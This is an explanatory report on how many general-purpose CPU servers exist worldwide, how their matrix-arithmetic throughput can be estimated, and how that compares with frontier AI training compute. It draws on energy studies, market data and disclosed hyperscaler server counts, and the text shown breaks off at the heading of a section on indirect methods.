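# The world's general-purpose servers: how many there are, how much matrix arithmetic they can do, and how that compares with frontier AI training

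## What is being counted, and why

A server is a computer that supplies data or services to other computers over a network. Most servers are in data centers, which are buildings or rooms with the power, cooling and network links to keep them running around the clock. Ordinary servers run on central processing units (CPUs), the same all-purpose type of chip used in laptops, and handle websites, payrolls, email and databases. A second kind, brought in for artificial intelligence (AI), uses accelerators, which are chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Developers train large AI models on these chips, the best known of which are graphics processing units (GPUs).

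CPUs can do the same arithmetic, only more slowly. But the world has tens of millions of servers without accelerators, and recent CPUs contain circuits for the kind of calculation that AI training needs, so together these servers have some capacity for training. To estimate that capacity, we need to know how many servers there are and how fast each one calculates. We also need the size of a training run to put the estimate in context.

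### Who counts servers, and who leaves them out

The comparison with AI training matters because of proposals to govern AI through its hardware. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that computing power is a good target for regulation because frontier training takes thousands of specialized chips in large data centers, and those chips are physical goods from a very concentrated supply chain. They explored an international registry of AI chips, which they define as high-end data-center chips aimed at AI, and recommended excluding non-AI computing from such schemes entirely to guard against overreach. Data collections tend to make the same distinction. *Machine Learning Hardware*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, covers more than 180 accelerators and no CPUs. A limit on training that works by counting AI chips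 thus leaves out general-purpose servers, though draft treaties and export rules differ in the details. How much this omission matters depends on how much those servers can compute.

Energy planners count the same machines because they use so much electricity. The market research firm Gartner (2026) forecast that conventional servers would use 195 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2026 and servers optimized for AI 175, but that the AI servers would use more in 2027. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates national use by multiplying the number of servers in operation by an average power draw, then adding storage, networking and cooling. The long-term outlook in *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock*, from the US Energy Information Administration, is also based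 partly on growth in the number of installed servers.

For chip makers, the servers are a market. The International Data Corporation (IDC) tracks shipments and revenue every quarter, and the Berkeley researchers take their shipment figures from IDC, so the energy count and the sales count draw on the same source. Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market finished 2025 with an all-time record*, reported that companies racing to adopt AI were buying more ordinary processors (CPUs) as well as GPUs.

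Planners want to know how much power servers use, and vendors want to know how many are sold and for how much. Neither group needs to know how many multiplications a server can do per second, so anyone who wants that figure has to derive it by combining their server counts with the chips' specifications.

### Servers, sockets and cores

Each CPU in a server sits in a socket on the main board, and most servers have one or two sockets. The CPU contains cores, independent processing units that can each work on a different task. Otus, a supercomputer at Paderborn University in Germany, is a useful example because its operators published both specifications and measurements. *Otus Supercomputer* (Ehtesabi, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) describes servers with two sockets, each holding a 96-core AMD processor, for 192 cores in all. According to Smith and colleagues, some processors reached 192 cores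 in 2025. One socket can now do work that used to take two, so the number of servers alone is a poor guide to computing power.

A general-purpose server does all its computing on CPUs. An accelerated server also has GPUs or other accelerators, but it still needs CPUs, called host CPUs, to feed them data and manage their work. The Otus cluster, for example, has 684 CPU-only servers and 27 servers with four Nvidia H100 GPUs each, and all of them use the same model of AMD CPU. Anyone estimating the number of general-purpose servers from CPU sales must therefore subtract the host CPUs.

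The boundary between the two types is not exact. IDC classes a server as non-accelerated if the owner bought the accelerators separately and installed them later, so its count of non-accelerated servers includes some that now have accelerators. Companies also buy two-CPU servers for AI work, with extra memory and networking but no accelerator. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) puts these in a separate category, but they are general-purpose servers by the definition above. Server counts also depend on what counts as one server. Nvidia sells a rack with 72 GPUs as one product, and the report counts it as 18 servers with four GPUs each.

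They also sort data centers into nine types, from network closets to giant campuses, and three groups cover most of what follows:

- *Cloud or hyperscale* facilities belong to companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which run internet services at very large scale and rent out computing power. These companies are known as hyperscalers.
- *Enterprise* facilities belong to organizations that run servers for their own use. They range from proper data centers to a server room in a branch office.
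- *Colocation* facilities provide space, power, cooling and security, and tenants bring their own hardware.

The type of building affects how many servers one organization controls. A hyperscaler runs its own fleet, while a colocation site may hold many unrelated tenants' servers.

The installed base is the number of servers in operation at a given date. Analysts rarely observe it directly, so they usually estimate it by adding up shipments over as many recent years as a server typically lasts. The servers shipped in one year form a cohort and have broadly similar processors.

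### Operations, and operations per second

This report measures arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers in a format that can hold both very large and very small values. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Many authors write "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPS" for the speed, which makes the two easy to confuse.

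The work done in a training run is the hardware's peak speed multiplied by the running time and by the fraction of peak speed achieved, because hardware never runs at full speed throughout. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group sizes training runs, gives the example of an image model that took about 2,500 GPU-days on one type of GPU. Many GPUs shared the work, so the calendar time was much shorter. Each GPU had a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second, and Epoch AI assumed that the run achieved 30% of that. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds per day, 125 trillion operations per second and 30% gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

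Peak throughput is the hardware's speed on paper. TOP500, the project that ranks the world's fastest supercomputers, compares it in its *Frequently Asked Questions* to a speed of light for the machine, which no program will exceed. Sustained throughput is the rate the hardware maintains on real work, which is lower because processors wait for data from memory and from each other. *BOPS, Not FLOPS!* (2018) describes a six-core Intel server chip with a peak of 57.6 billion FLOP/s that reached 38.9 billion, or 68%, on a standard test that solves a large system of linear equations. Large training runs spread over many accelerators usually reach 30 to 50% of peak, according to Epoch AI.

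The count also depends on the number format. A computer can store a number in 64 bits, 32 bits (the format FP32), 16 bits (BF16 is the common choice in AI) or fewer. Shorter numbers are less precise, but the same circuits can process more of them at once. A 512-bit register, which holds the numbers a modern core processes in one instruction, fits eight 64-bit numbers or thirty-two 16-bit ones. If the core has instructions for the shorter format, its FLOP/s rises in proportion. TOP500 requires 64-bit arithmetic for its rankings, whereas most AI training uses 16 bits or fewer, so a supercomputer's published speed can greatly understate what it could do for AI. Epoch AI counts each operation in a training run as one operation, whatever its precision.

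### How much arithmetic a training run takes

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, arranged in grids called matrices. To process text, the model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another. Training handles many tokens together, so nearly all of the work is multiplying matrices by matrices. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* from Google DeepMind, notes that doubling the side length of two square matrices multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data to be moved by only four. Large matrices therefore keep the arithmetic circuits busy instead of idle while data arrives from memory, which is a large part of why developers choose designs built around them.

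It also makes the work easy to count. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then runs a backward pass to find out how to change the parameters so that the prediction improves. At each layer this takes two more matrix products of the same size. One works out how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and the other how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the layer before needs for its own correction. As the derivation in *TESSERA v2* (2026) shows, each product costs another 2 FLOP per parameter, for a total of 6. Hence the standard rule:

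**training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

For a small model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens of text, the rule gives 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Hardware that sustained 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would need 1.2 million seconds for the training, or about two weeks.

The rule is a mostly good approximation, but it leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in the passage. This was reasonable for the models in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, where attention typically took less than 10% of the total computation. The share grows with the length of the passage. In the textbook's calculation, attention takes as much computation as everything else only when the passage is eight times as long, in tokens, as the model is wide, or about 64,000 tokens for a large model.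 Attention is itself mostly matrix multiplication, so including it doesn't change the kind of hardware that suits training.

Some models are divided into "experts" and use only a few of them for each token. For these models, the parameter count should include only the parameters in use, which can be far fewer than the total. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later, and the rule leaves out this extra work. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) reports that the factor usually falls between 5 and 8. This uncertainty is small compared with the uncertainty about the servers.

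### From a count of servers to a speed

The throughput of a stock of servers follows from one identity:

**throughput = servers × sockets per server × cores per socket × clock rate × operations per core per cycle × fraction sustained**

The clock rate is the number of steps, or cycles, that a core takes each second, typically a few billion. Operations per cycle is the term that has changed most over the years. A plain core multiplies one pair of numbers at a time. A vector unit applies one instruction to a row of numbers, and a matrix unit applies one instruction to blocks of numbers.

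The Otus measurements show how a server's peak depends on the clock rate used to calculate it. Each core has two vector units, and each unit handles eight 64-bit numbers at once. The instruction that matters for matrix work multiplies and adds in one step, which counts as two operations, so each core can do 32 operations per cycle. With 192 cores at the official base rate of 2.6 billion cycles per second, the server's peak is 16.0 trillion FLOP/s. Ehtesabi and colleagues measured 21.3 trillion when they ran a test loop of only these instructions, because the cores were running at 3.5 billion cycles per second. At that speed, the peak would be 21.6 trillion. Specification sheets usually list more than one clock rate.

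Raising one term can also lower another. With instructions half as wide, the same cores ran at almost 4 billion cycles per second. Full-width instructions doubled the operations per cycle but raised measured throughput by only about 76%, because the clock slowed down. A test loop that never waits for memory shows only the best case, so the fraction sustained in real training has to come from measurements of real training.

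That fraction is also different from utilization as energy researchers use the word, which means how busy a server is on average with its normal work. A server that averages 20% utilization can still sustain a high fraction of its peak when multiplying matrices. The identity gives what the stock could do if it did nothing else, not how much of that capacity is spare.

For a mixed stock, it is safest to apply the identity to each cohort separately and add up the results. Multiplying averages underestimates the total because newer servers tend to have both more cores and more operations per cycle per core. Suppose half the servers have 50 cores that each do 32 operations per cycle, and the other half have 150 cores that each do 64. The true average is 5,600 operations per cycle per server, but multiplying the average number of cores (100) by the average operations per core (48) gives 4,800,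 which is 14% too low. The error grows as the differences between generations increase.

The totals are too large to grasp easily, so analysts express them in terms of a familiar chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. For example, a million Google chips, each with 2.3 times the H100's throughput, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak throughput in 8-bit formats. In this report, an H100-equivalent is a quantity of hardware with the same peak 16-bit throughput as one H100, roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The choice of format seldom matters for accelerators, since halving the bits usually doubles the speed. That ratio varies more among server CPUs, and many older ones have no 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, so this report uses their FP32 rate instead. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it compares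 specifications on paper, and two sets of hardware with equal peaks can perform very differently on the same training run.

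## The first counts of servers and of world computing capacity, 2000 to 2020

The server counts of the 2000s grew out of an argument about electricity. In 1999 an article in *Forbes*, "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", claimed that computers were creating a huge demand for power. Researchers who checked the claim found that it greatly overstated the demand, and the dispute led to the first peer-reviewed measurements of data centers. This energy research produced fairly good counts of servers but no figure for their speed. Other researchers, some of them interested in when AI might match the human brain, added up the computing capacity of all the world's computers, including games consoles. Servers made up a tiny part of that total.

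### Counting servers to estimate electricity use

In *Estimating Total Power Consumption by Servers in the U.S. and the World* (2007), Koomey, a scientist at Berkeley Lab, took the number of servers from IDC and estimated their power draw based on the most popular models in each price class. By IDC's figures, the number of servers in the world nearly doubled between the end of 2000 and the end of 2005, and Koomey found that their electricity use doubled too. The table gives the server counts in millions.

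| Year | Shipped, world | Retired, world | In operation at year-end, world | In operation at year-end, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 14.1 | 5.6 |
| 2001 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 17.6 | 6.6 |
| 2002 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 18.5 | 7.4 |
| 2003 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 20.1 | 8.1 |
| 2004 | 6.3 | 1.7 | 24.7 | 9.1 |
| 2005 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 10.3 |

Nearly all the growth was in what IDC calls volume servers, which cost less than $25,000 each and made up 95% of the world's stock by 2005. The count includes scientific computers and servers outside data centers, and each blade (a thin server that slots into a shared chassis) counts as one server.

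A year later, Koomey (2008), in *Worldwide electricity used in data centers*, broke down the 2005 total by region. The United States had 10.3 million servers, Western Europe 7.4 million, Japan 2.6 million, the rest of Asia and the Pacific 3.7 million, and all other countries 3.4 million. The American and world totals come from IDC, and Koomey estimated the other regions' totals from their shipments.

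Congress had meanwhile asked for its own study. *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency* (Brown, Masanet and colleagues, 2007) extended the American count to 2006, when it reached 11.0 million, and estimated what kinds of rooms the servers were in. About 37% of volume servers were in closets and server rooms of less than 500 square feet, and only 30% were in the largest class of data center. The split came from one set of IDC data for 2005, which the researchers could not check against anything else. If it is roughly right, a large share of American servers was spread among very many owners.

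### Shipments multiplied by lifetime

IDC estimated the installed base in the usual way, from shipments and server lifetimes, and judged the lifetimes from service contracts and surveys. If ten servers ship every year and each lasts five years, fifty are in operation at any time. When shipments are growing, the installed base is the sum of the last five years' shipments.

In Koomey's table, world server shipments from 2001 to 2005 were 4.2, 4.4, 5.2, 6.3 and 7.0 million, a total of 27.1 million. IDC put the installed base at the end of 2005 at 27.3 million, so its figures imply that servers lasted just over five years on average.

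Berkeley Lab later put the rule into a formula. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2016), in an earlier edition of the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, noticed that IDC's American installed base was always larger than the last four years' shipments and smaller than the last five. They therefore calculated what fraction of the oldest of those five cohorts was still running:

**fraction = (installed base − shipments of the latest four years) ÷ shipments of the year before those four**

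The fraction averaged 0.4, which gives a lifetime of about 4.4 years. With that lifetime, the world shipments above give a count of 24.6 million servers, made up of 22.9 million from 2002 to 2005 and 0.4 × 4.2 million from 2001. This is 10% below IDC's figure, so an error of about half a year in the assumed lifetime changes the count by about a tenth.

The 4.4 years is not an independent measure of how long owners keep their servers, though. IDC had already assumed a lifetime when it estimated the installed base from shipments, so the formula largely recovers that assumption.

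The retirements in the table are another reason for caution. Koomey calculated them by subtraction, as the number of servers that must have left the installed base for the other figures to balance. They fell to 1.7 million in 2004 and rose to 4.5 million in 2005. Owners are unlikely to have nearly tripled their disposals in one year, so some of the swing is probably noise in the installed-base estimates. The size of the installed base is more reliable than its changes from year to year.

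IDC also missed some servers. Google had long assembled its own from parts, and Koomey cited a press estimate of 450,000, which would have added 1.7% to the world's volume servers if none of them were in IDC's data. For 2010 he guessed 900,000, or 2.8%. Journalists had told him a million, but he lowered the figure to stay under a limit that Google gave him for its total electricity use. Koomey thought IDC's figures probably also left out servers that were switched on but no longer doing anything, which according to anecdotal reports made up 10 to 30% of the servers in many data centers.

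### A forecast that was too high by a quarter

In 2007 IDC expected the world to have 41.2 million servers by 2010, including 15.8 million in the United States. Koomey (2011), in *Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010*, estimated that the actual numbers for 2010 were 32.7 million and 11.9 million. The forecast was therefore too high by about a quarter for the world and a third for the United States.

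Koomey gave two main reasons: the financial crisis of 2008 and virtualization, in which software lets one physical server do the work of several by running "virtual machines" side by side. According to Brown and colleagues, IDC had already cut its forecast for growth by 2010 in shipments of x86 servers (the ordinary kind, with Intel or AMD processors) from 61% to 39% to account for virtualization. Without that cut, the forecast for the United States would have been nearly 19 million servers.

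The 2010 figure of 32.7 million servers is not directly comparable with the table, because IDC had since revised its data. The revision lowered the 2005 count from 27.3 million to 25.1 million. In the revised series, the stock grew by 30% from 2005 to 2010, compared with the 20% implied by the old 2005 count.

According to the 2016 Berkeley Lab report, growth in American server shipments slowed from 15% a year between 2000 and 2005 to 5% a year between 2005 and 2010, and 3% a year after that. Nearly all the growth after 2010 was in servers for hyperscale data centers, whose owners increasingly bought directly from manufacturers such as Quanta and Wistron instead of from brands such as Dell and Hewlett-Packard.

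IDC had not explicitly tracked these "unbranded" servers at the time of Koomey's 2011 study, and his count closely matches the later report's figures for branded servers alone. To estimate the number of unbranded servers, the Berkeley researchers estimated the share of all servers in hyperscale data centers and assumed that unbranded servers spread through those data centers along an S-shaped curve. They then adjusted the result to fit IDC's estimates for 2008 to 2010 and its shipment data for later years. The count of unbranded servers, the fastest-growing part of the stock, therefore relied most on assumptions.

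The report shows its yearly totals only in charts. It adds a distinction between volume servers with one socket and those with two or more, which matters for computing power.

### Servers up 30%, workloads up sixfold

*Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) applied the same kind of accounting to the whole world for 2010 to 2018. Koomey, a co-author, listed the main results in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020). The number of physical servers rose by 30%, while the number of workloads and compute instances rose 6.5-fold, so the average server hosted five times as many instances in 2018 as in 2010 (6.5 ÷ 1.3). A compute instance is a virtual machine running on a physical server, a unit the researchers took from the network company Cisco. Electricity use rose only slightly, from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours.

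Several well-known forecasts had reached very different results. Masanet and Lei describe how these forecasts were made in *How much energy do data centers really use?* (2020). Detailed counts are slow and expensive and appear only every few years, so analysts filled the gaps by scaling up an old count with an indicator of demand. Andrae and Edler (2015) used internet traffic, and Belkhir and Elmeligi (2018) used investment in data centers. In some of these forecasts, electricity use doubled between 2010 and 2020 and then tripled or quadrupled by 2030.

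Demand can grow much faster than the equipment that serves it. Internet traffic rose elevenfold from 2010 to 2018. If electricity use had kept pace, data centers would have used more than 2,000 terawatt-hours in 2018, ten times the actual figure. The published extrapolations were less crude, but they could not account for servers doing more work per unit of energy. Virtualization put more applications on each server, servers became more efficient, and work moved to large data centers, which have better cooling and keep their servers busier. The 2016 Berkeley Lab report assumed that servers in hyperscale data centers ran at 45% of capacity in 2010, against 10% in companies' own data centers. At those rates, one hyperscale server does the work of four or five in-house servers of the same speed.

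Scaling Koomey's 2010 server count by the growth in workloads would make the same mistake, giving about 200 million servers in 2018. Applying the 30% growth in servers that Masanet and colleagues reported gives about 43 million. Even that is rough, since Koomey's count left out Google's servers and Masanet and colleagues may have started from a different base.

Their result does not show what happened after 2018. Masanet and Lei warned that demand, especially from AI, could begin to grow faster than efficiency improved. By 2024 Shehabi and colleagues were modelling accelerated servers separately from conventional ones, a distinction missing from the earlier counts.

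A reliable total also helps test other estimates. One claim about the carbon emissions of watching Netflix assumed that the data centers behind it used 370 terawatt-hours a year. Masanet and Lei point out that this is 1.8 times as much as all the world's data centers used. A similar check, using money instead of electricity, exposed a problem in the early estimates of world computing capacity.

### All the world's computation

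Those estimates start from "The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information", which Martin Hilbert and Priscila López published in *Science* in 2011. They tracked 60 kinds of technology from 1986 to 2007 and estimated how many instructions per second each kind of computer could carry out. An instruction is one basic step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Their total for 2007 was about 2 × 10²⁰ instructions per second.

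General-purpose computers accounted for 3% of this, down from 40% in 1986. The rest was in application-specific chips, which do a narrower range of tasks and include GPUs. Naik's 2014 research notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, summarize the figures and break down the 3%. Personal computers had 66% of general-purpose capacity, games consoles 25% and mobile phones 6%. Servers and mainframes had 3%, and supercomputers 0.03%.

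Servers thus had 3% of 3%, or about a thousandth, of the world's computing capacity in 2007. Their share of the work done was larger, because most personal computers sit idle most of the time. Servers and mainframes made up 11% of the general-purpose computing capacity in use.

Naik guessed that in 2014 all the world's computers, running at full capacity, could perform between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP/s, though he added that the energy costs would be prohibitive. The low end roughly matches the earlier trend. Hilbert and López had found that application-specific capacity was growing by more than 80% a year, and six or seven more years at that rate would raise it from 2 × 10²⁰ to roughly 10²². Naik presented the notes as a resource for other researchers, and nobody had independently vetted them.

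### Hardware worth more than the world

Two years later, Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts estimated what all this hardware would have cost (Grace 2016). She first tripled Naik's range to allow for growth since 2014, which gave 3 × 10²² to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. At the best price she knew of, about $3 for a billion FLOP/s, the world's computers would have been worth between $10¹⁴ and $10¹⁶. Total global wealth was about $2.5 × 10¹⁴, so computers would have made up between 40% and 4,000% of it.

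Grace considered whether some large projects might have bought their hardware far more cheaply, but her price data already included supercomputers. She also considered whether the wealth figure was wrong, but a comparison with annual world output gave a similarly absurd result. The hardware estimate was therefore probably wrong.

AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* replaced it with an estimate based on spending:

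1. The world spent very roughly $300 billion to $1,500 billion on computing hardware in 2015.
2. At $3 per billion FLOP/s, that money would buy 10²⁰ to 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.
3. If hardware lasts about three years and spending was similar in each of them, the stock is three times as large, or 3 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.
4. Buyers don't always choose the cheapest hardware, and spending in the earlier years was probably lower. Allowing for this reduces the bottom of the range to 7.5 × 10¹⁹.
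5. But Hilbert and López had already found 2 × 10²⁰ in 2007, and the stock is unlikely to have shrunk since. AI Impacts therefore raised the bottom again.

The final estimate for the end of 2015 was 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. It uses the shipments-times-lifetime rule again, but counts dollars instead of servers. The range equals the peak speed of 200,000 to 1.5 million H100s, though the estimate and the H100 figure may use different number formats.

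The new estimate lowered the implied spending on hardware to between 0.3% and 1.9% of world output, which is plausible. But if it is right, the world's computing capacity grew by no more than 25% a year after 2007, having grown several times as fast for the previous two decades. Grace acknowledged this puzzle and didn't know why growth would have slowed so much.

The 2007 figure is plausible when checked against cost. Grace found that the hardware in Hilbert and López's inventory would have been worth about $1 trillion, or 1.5% of that year's world output. Her calculation used a price of about $5 per billion instructions per second, whereas the price for 2015 was $3 per billion FLOP/s. If the two units were equivalent, computing would have become only 40% cheaper in eight years. That would explain most of the slowdown, and AI Impacts did suggest that prices might have stopped falling so fast.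 But the 2015 price may instead have been too high, or the units may not be equivalent. If the true 2015 price was a tenth as high, the same spending bought ten times the capacity. AI Impacts has since marked the page as out of date and said that it may have been inaccurate even for 2015.

### Why these figures don't give the servers' matrix throughput

Servers and mainframes had 3% of the world's general-purpose computing capacity in 2007, or about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ instructions per second. Judging by IDC's revised figures, there were just under 30 million of them, so each averaged between 6 and 7 billion instructions per second, which is believable for the time.

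It is still not a figure for matrix arithmetic, because many instructions do no arithmetic while others do a great deal. On the Otus servers, one instruction can perform from 0 to 16 FLOP with 64-bit numbers, and more with shorter ones. Grace and AI Impacts treated instructions and FLOP as roughly equal. Naik did too, but he left himself a note that the conversion needed discussion. This matters little in an estimate that spans a factor of seven or more, but it would ruin an estimate for server CPUs because their operations per instruction have changed so much, especially with the matrix units that came after all of these studies.

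The spending method has a different problem. It assumes that all the money went on the cheapest arithmetic available, which in 2015 meant GPUs. But companies bought servers to run databases and websites, and also paid for memory, storage and reliability. We also can't work out the servers' capacity from the total. If their share was still around a thousandth, it was far smaller than the uncertainty in the total.

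The energy studies are a better starting point because they count the right machines. For the throughput formula, they provide the number of servers and, from 2016, some information about sockets, but nothing on cores, clock rates or operations per cycle. Electricity use can't replace these figures because, according to the 2016 Berkeley Lab report, the power a server needed had stayed fairly constant since 2005 while its computing performance kept rising. Workload counts can't replace them either, because a virtual machine may use a small part of one core or many whole cores.

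IDC gave Koomey more detailed data, which broke down the installed base of servers by manufacturer and model for 1998 to 2003. Someone with this data could look up the processors sold in each model and estimate the throughput of all the servers. Koomey used it to estimate power use, and he could not publish the number of servers of each model because those figures were confidential.

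## How cloud companies came to hold the largest CPU fleets

In 2006 more than a third of American volume servers were in closets and small server rooms, and Google probably had less than 2% of the world's stock. By 2025 more than half of all new servers were going to cloud data centers. A handful of companies now own very large fleets, and several of these companies have more than a million servers each. Most don't publish regular counts, so outsiders have to estimate the totals from buildings, electricity use, company accounts and executives' occasional remarks.

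### From company machine rooms to the cloud

In August 2006 Amazon Web Services (AWS), the retailer's computing arm, began renting out virtual servers by the hour under the name EC2. According to Channy Yun's *Happy 20th Birthday, Amazon EC2* (AWS, 2026), the service started with one type of virtual server in one region. It now has more than 1,200 types in 39 regions. Customers who rent don't have to own enough machines for their busiest day, and the cloud company can run one customer's work on machines that another doesn't need at the time.

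The cloud rental business was concentrated from early on. In slides for a talk, Hamilton (2014), a vice president and engineer at AWS, wrote that AWS had five times as much cloud capacity in use as 14 competitors combined. He also wrote that AWS installed enough servers every day to have run all of Amazon when the company had annual revenue of $7 billion. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data center industry, put AWS's share of the cloud market at 34%, Microsoft's at 21% and Google's at 11%.

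Those are shares of rented computing, not of servers. *Meta’s Hyperscale Infrastructure*, a paper on the company's data centers, lists seven hyperscalers: Alibaba, Amazon, ByteDance, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Tencent. Cloud market figures leave out Meta's servers, which mostly run its own services, such as Facebook and Instagram. They also leave out the servers behind Google's search engine.

*Global server market and shipments, 2026* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that cloud data centers took 49% of the world's new servers in 2024 and 57% in 2025. Hsiao, an analyst at the Taiwanese firm DIGITIMES, expected total shipments to grow by 19.2% in 2026 to nearly 20 million. That implies shipments of about 17 million in 2025, with about 9.5 million going to cloud data centers and 7 million to everyone else. These figures include accelerated servers. If the cloud took a smaller share of new servers in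 earlier years, its share of the servers in operation is lower than 57%, probably around half.

Enterprises are still large buyers. Gartner's *Forecast Analysis* (O'Connell, Tian and colleagues, 2024) forecast that they would take 5.6 million servers in 2024. Colocation means keeping servers in a building that another company runs, so it overlaps with the cloud and enterprise shares. For example, a server that Microsoft keeps in a rented hall counts as both cloud and colocation. Pilz and Heim estimate that roughly 60% of data centers are run by the hardware's owner and 40% are colocation sites, and cloud companies use both.

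### What the seven companies have disclosed

Google was the first to reach a million servers, counting every machine it had already scrapped. *How Servers does Google have?*, a blog post that quotes a visitor to one of the company's sites, dates the millionth server to July 2008. The visitor also learned that 49,923 servers were running that day at Lenoir, North Carolina. Otherwise, Google had long said only that it had "hundreds of thousands" of servers.

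In July 2013, Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said in a speech that Microsoft had "something over a million servers", that Google had more and that Amazon had slightly fewer, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Ballmer*. Gohring (2013), in *Microsoft’s one million servers*, doubted that he knew his competitors' numbers. She took him to mean that Facebook had around 100,000, but a Facebook manager had spoken of "hundreds of thousands" a month earlier, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Who Has the Most Web Servers?*. Gohring also cited an outside estimate of 900,000 for Google that a Stanford professor had deduced from the company's energy data. This looks like Koomey's guess for 2010 again, so it doesn't count as separate evidence.

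Hamilton was surprised that Microsoft had released a server count at all. He wrote in Perspectives' *Counting Servers is Hard* that companies rarely boast of their server counts, mainly because even skilled observers can easily misread a single figure. Two years later, TechRadar's *This is Microsoft's entire cloud universe on one slide* repeated Microsoft's figure of more than a million, now for "production servers". Darrow (2015), in *Microsoft exec*, could still say only that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had hundreds of thousands of servers, possibly millions.

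In April 2021, Microsoft (2021) reported having over 4 million servers in more than 200 data centers. If its 2013 and 2021 server counts were both roughly accurate, the fleet grew by about 20% a year over that period. Despite its age, the 2021 count is still the most useful first-hand figure for any of the seven.

Amazon had never released a server count when Gohring wrote, and since then it has mostly published figures for parts of its business. Hamilton said at a 2014 conference that a typical AWS data center had at least 50,000 servers, according to AIwire's *A Rare Peek Into The Massive Scale of AWS* (2014). Amazon also publishes activity figures, and RedMonk's *Commentary on some of the interesting numbers from AWS re:Invent* highlighted one of them, 60 million virtual servers launched on EC2 per day. This can't be converted into a number of physical servers without knowing how long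 each virtual server runs and how many share a machine. If each ran for an hour, 2.5 million would be running at any moment, and if each ran for a day, 60 million would.

Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging service WeChat, announced in May 2019 that it had passed a million servers. A vice president told a conference that it was the first Chinese company to do so and one of five in the world, according to Xinhua's *Tencent becomes China's first company with over 1 mln servers* (2019). Huawei, one of its suppliers, said in a case study that Tencent had more than 100,000 Huawei servers by the end of 2013.

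Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, publish no regular count of their servers. Alibaba and Google have both released records of the jobs on some of their machines for researchers who study scheduling. Google's 2019 records cover eight clusters of about 12,000 machines each, and Alibaba's 2018 records cover about 4,000 machines. Because these are samples, they give only a very low minimum for the size of either company's fleet.

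Outsiders have tried hardest to estimate the number of servers at Amazon. In an early estimate described by ITPro Today, a researcher named Liu worked out the number of racks in each location and assumed 64 servers per rack, for a total of about 450,000. The assumption was shaky because photographs from 2011 showed bulkier servers in Amazon's racks. Constellation Research's *AWS gives infrastructure insights* later multiplied the number of data centers by the number of servers in each to get more than 4 million, which it called a back-of-a-napkin calculation.

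The table lists the figures in order. Two of them are about Amazon's own Graviton processors. The first is from Amazon's *AWS Graviton4 is the most powerful and energy-efficient AWS processor to date* (2023), and the second is from 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026), a Chinese news report on AWS's annual conference.

| Company | Date | Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First-hand** | | | | |
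| Google | July 2008 | 1 million | Servers to date, including scrapped ones | *How Servers does Google have?* |
| Google | By 2013 | 49,923 | Servers running at one site | *How Servers does Google have?* |
| Meta (then Facebook) | June 2013 | "Hundreds of thousands" | Servers | Data Center Knowledge |
| Microsoft | July 2013 | Over 1 million | Servers in its data centers | Data Center Knowledge |
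| Amazon | Nov. 2014 | At least 50,000 | Servers in a typical data center | AIwire |
| Microsoft | 2015 | Over 1 million | "Production servers" | TechRadar |
| Tencent | May 2019 | Over 1 million | Servers | Xinhua |
| Microsoft | April 2021 | Over 4 million | Servers in 200+ data centers | Microsoft |
| Amazon | Nov. 2023 | Over 2 million | Graviton processors built to date | Amazon |
| Meta | Dec. 2026 | Tens of millions | Graviton cores it uses at AWS | 金融界 |
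| Alibaba, ByteDance | – | No regular count | – | – |
| **Outside estimates and suppliers** | | | | |
| Google | 2010 | About 900,000 | Servers, from energy use | Gohring |
| Amazon | About 2012 | 450,000 | Servers, from racks | ITPro Today |
| Tencent | End of 2013 | Over 100,000 | Servers from Huawei only | Huawei |
| Amazon | Undated | Over 4 million | Servers, from data centers | Constellation Research |

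The table isn't enough to rank the seven companies, because 2013 is the only year with first-hand totals from two of them, Microsoft and Facebook, and Facebook's is vague. The totals also don't separate accelerated servers from the rest, a distinction that is very important now but made little difference in 2013.

### Indirect methods

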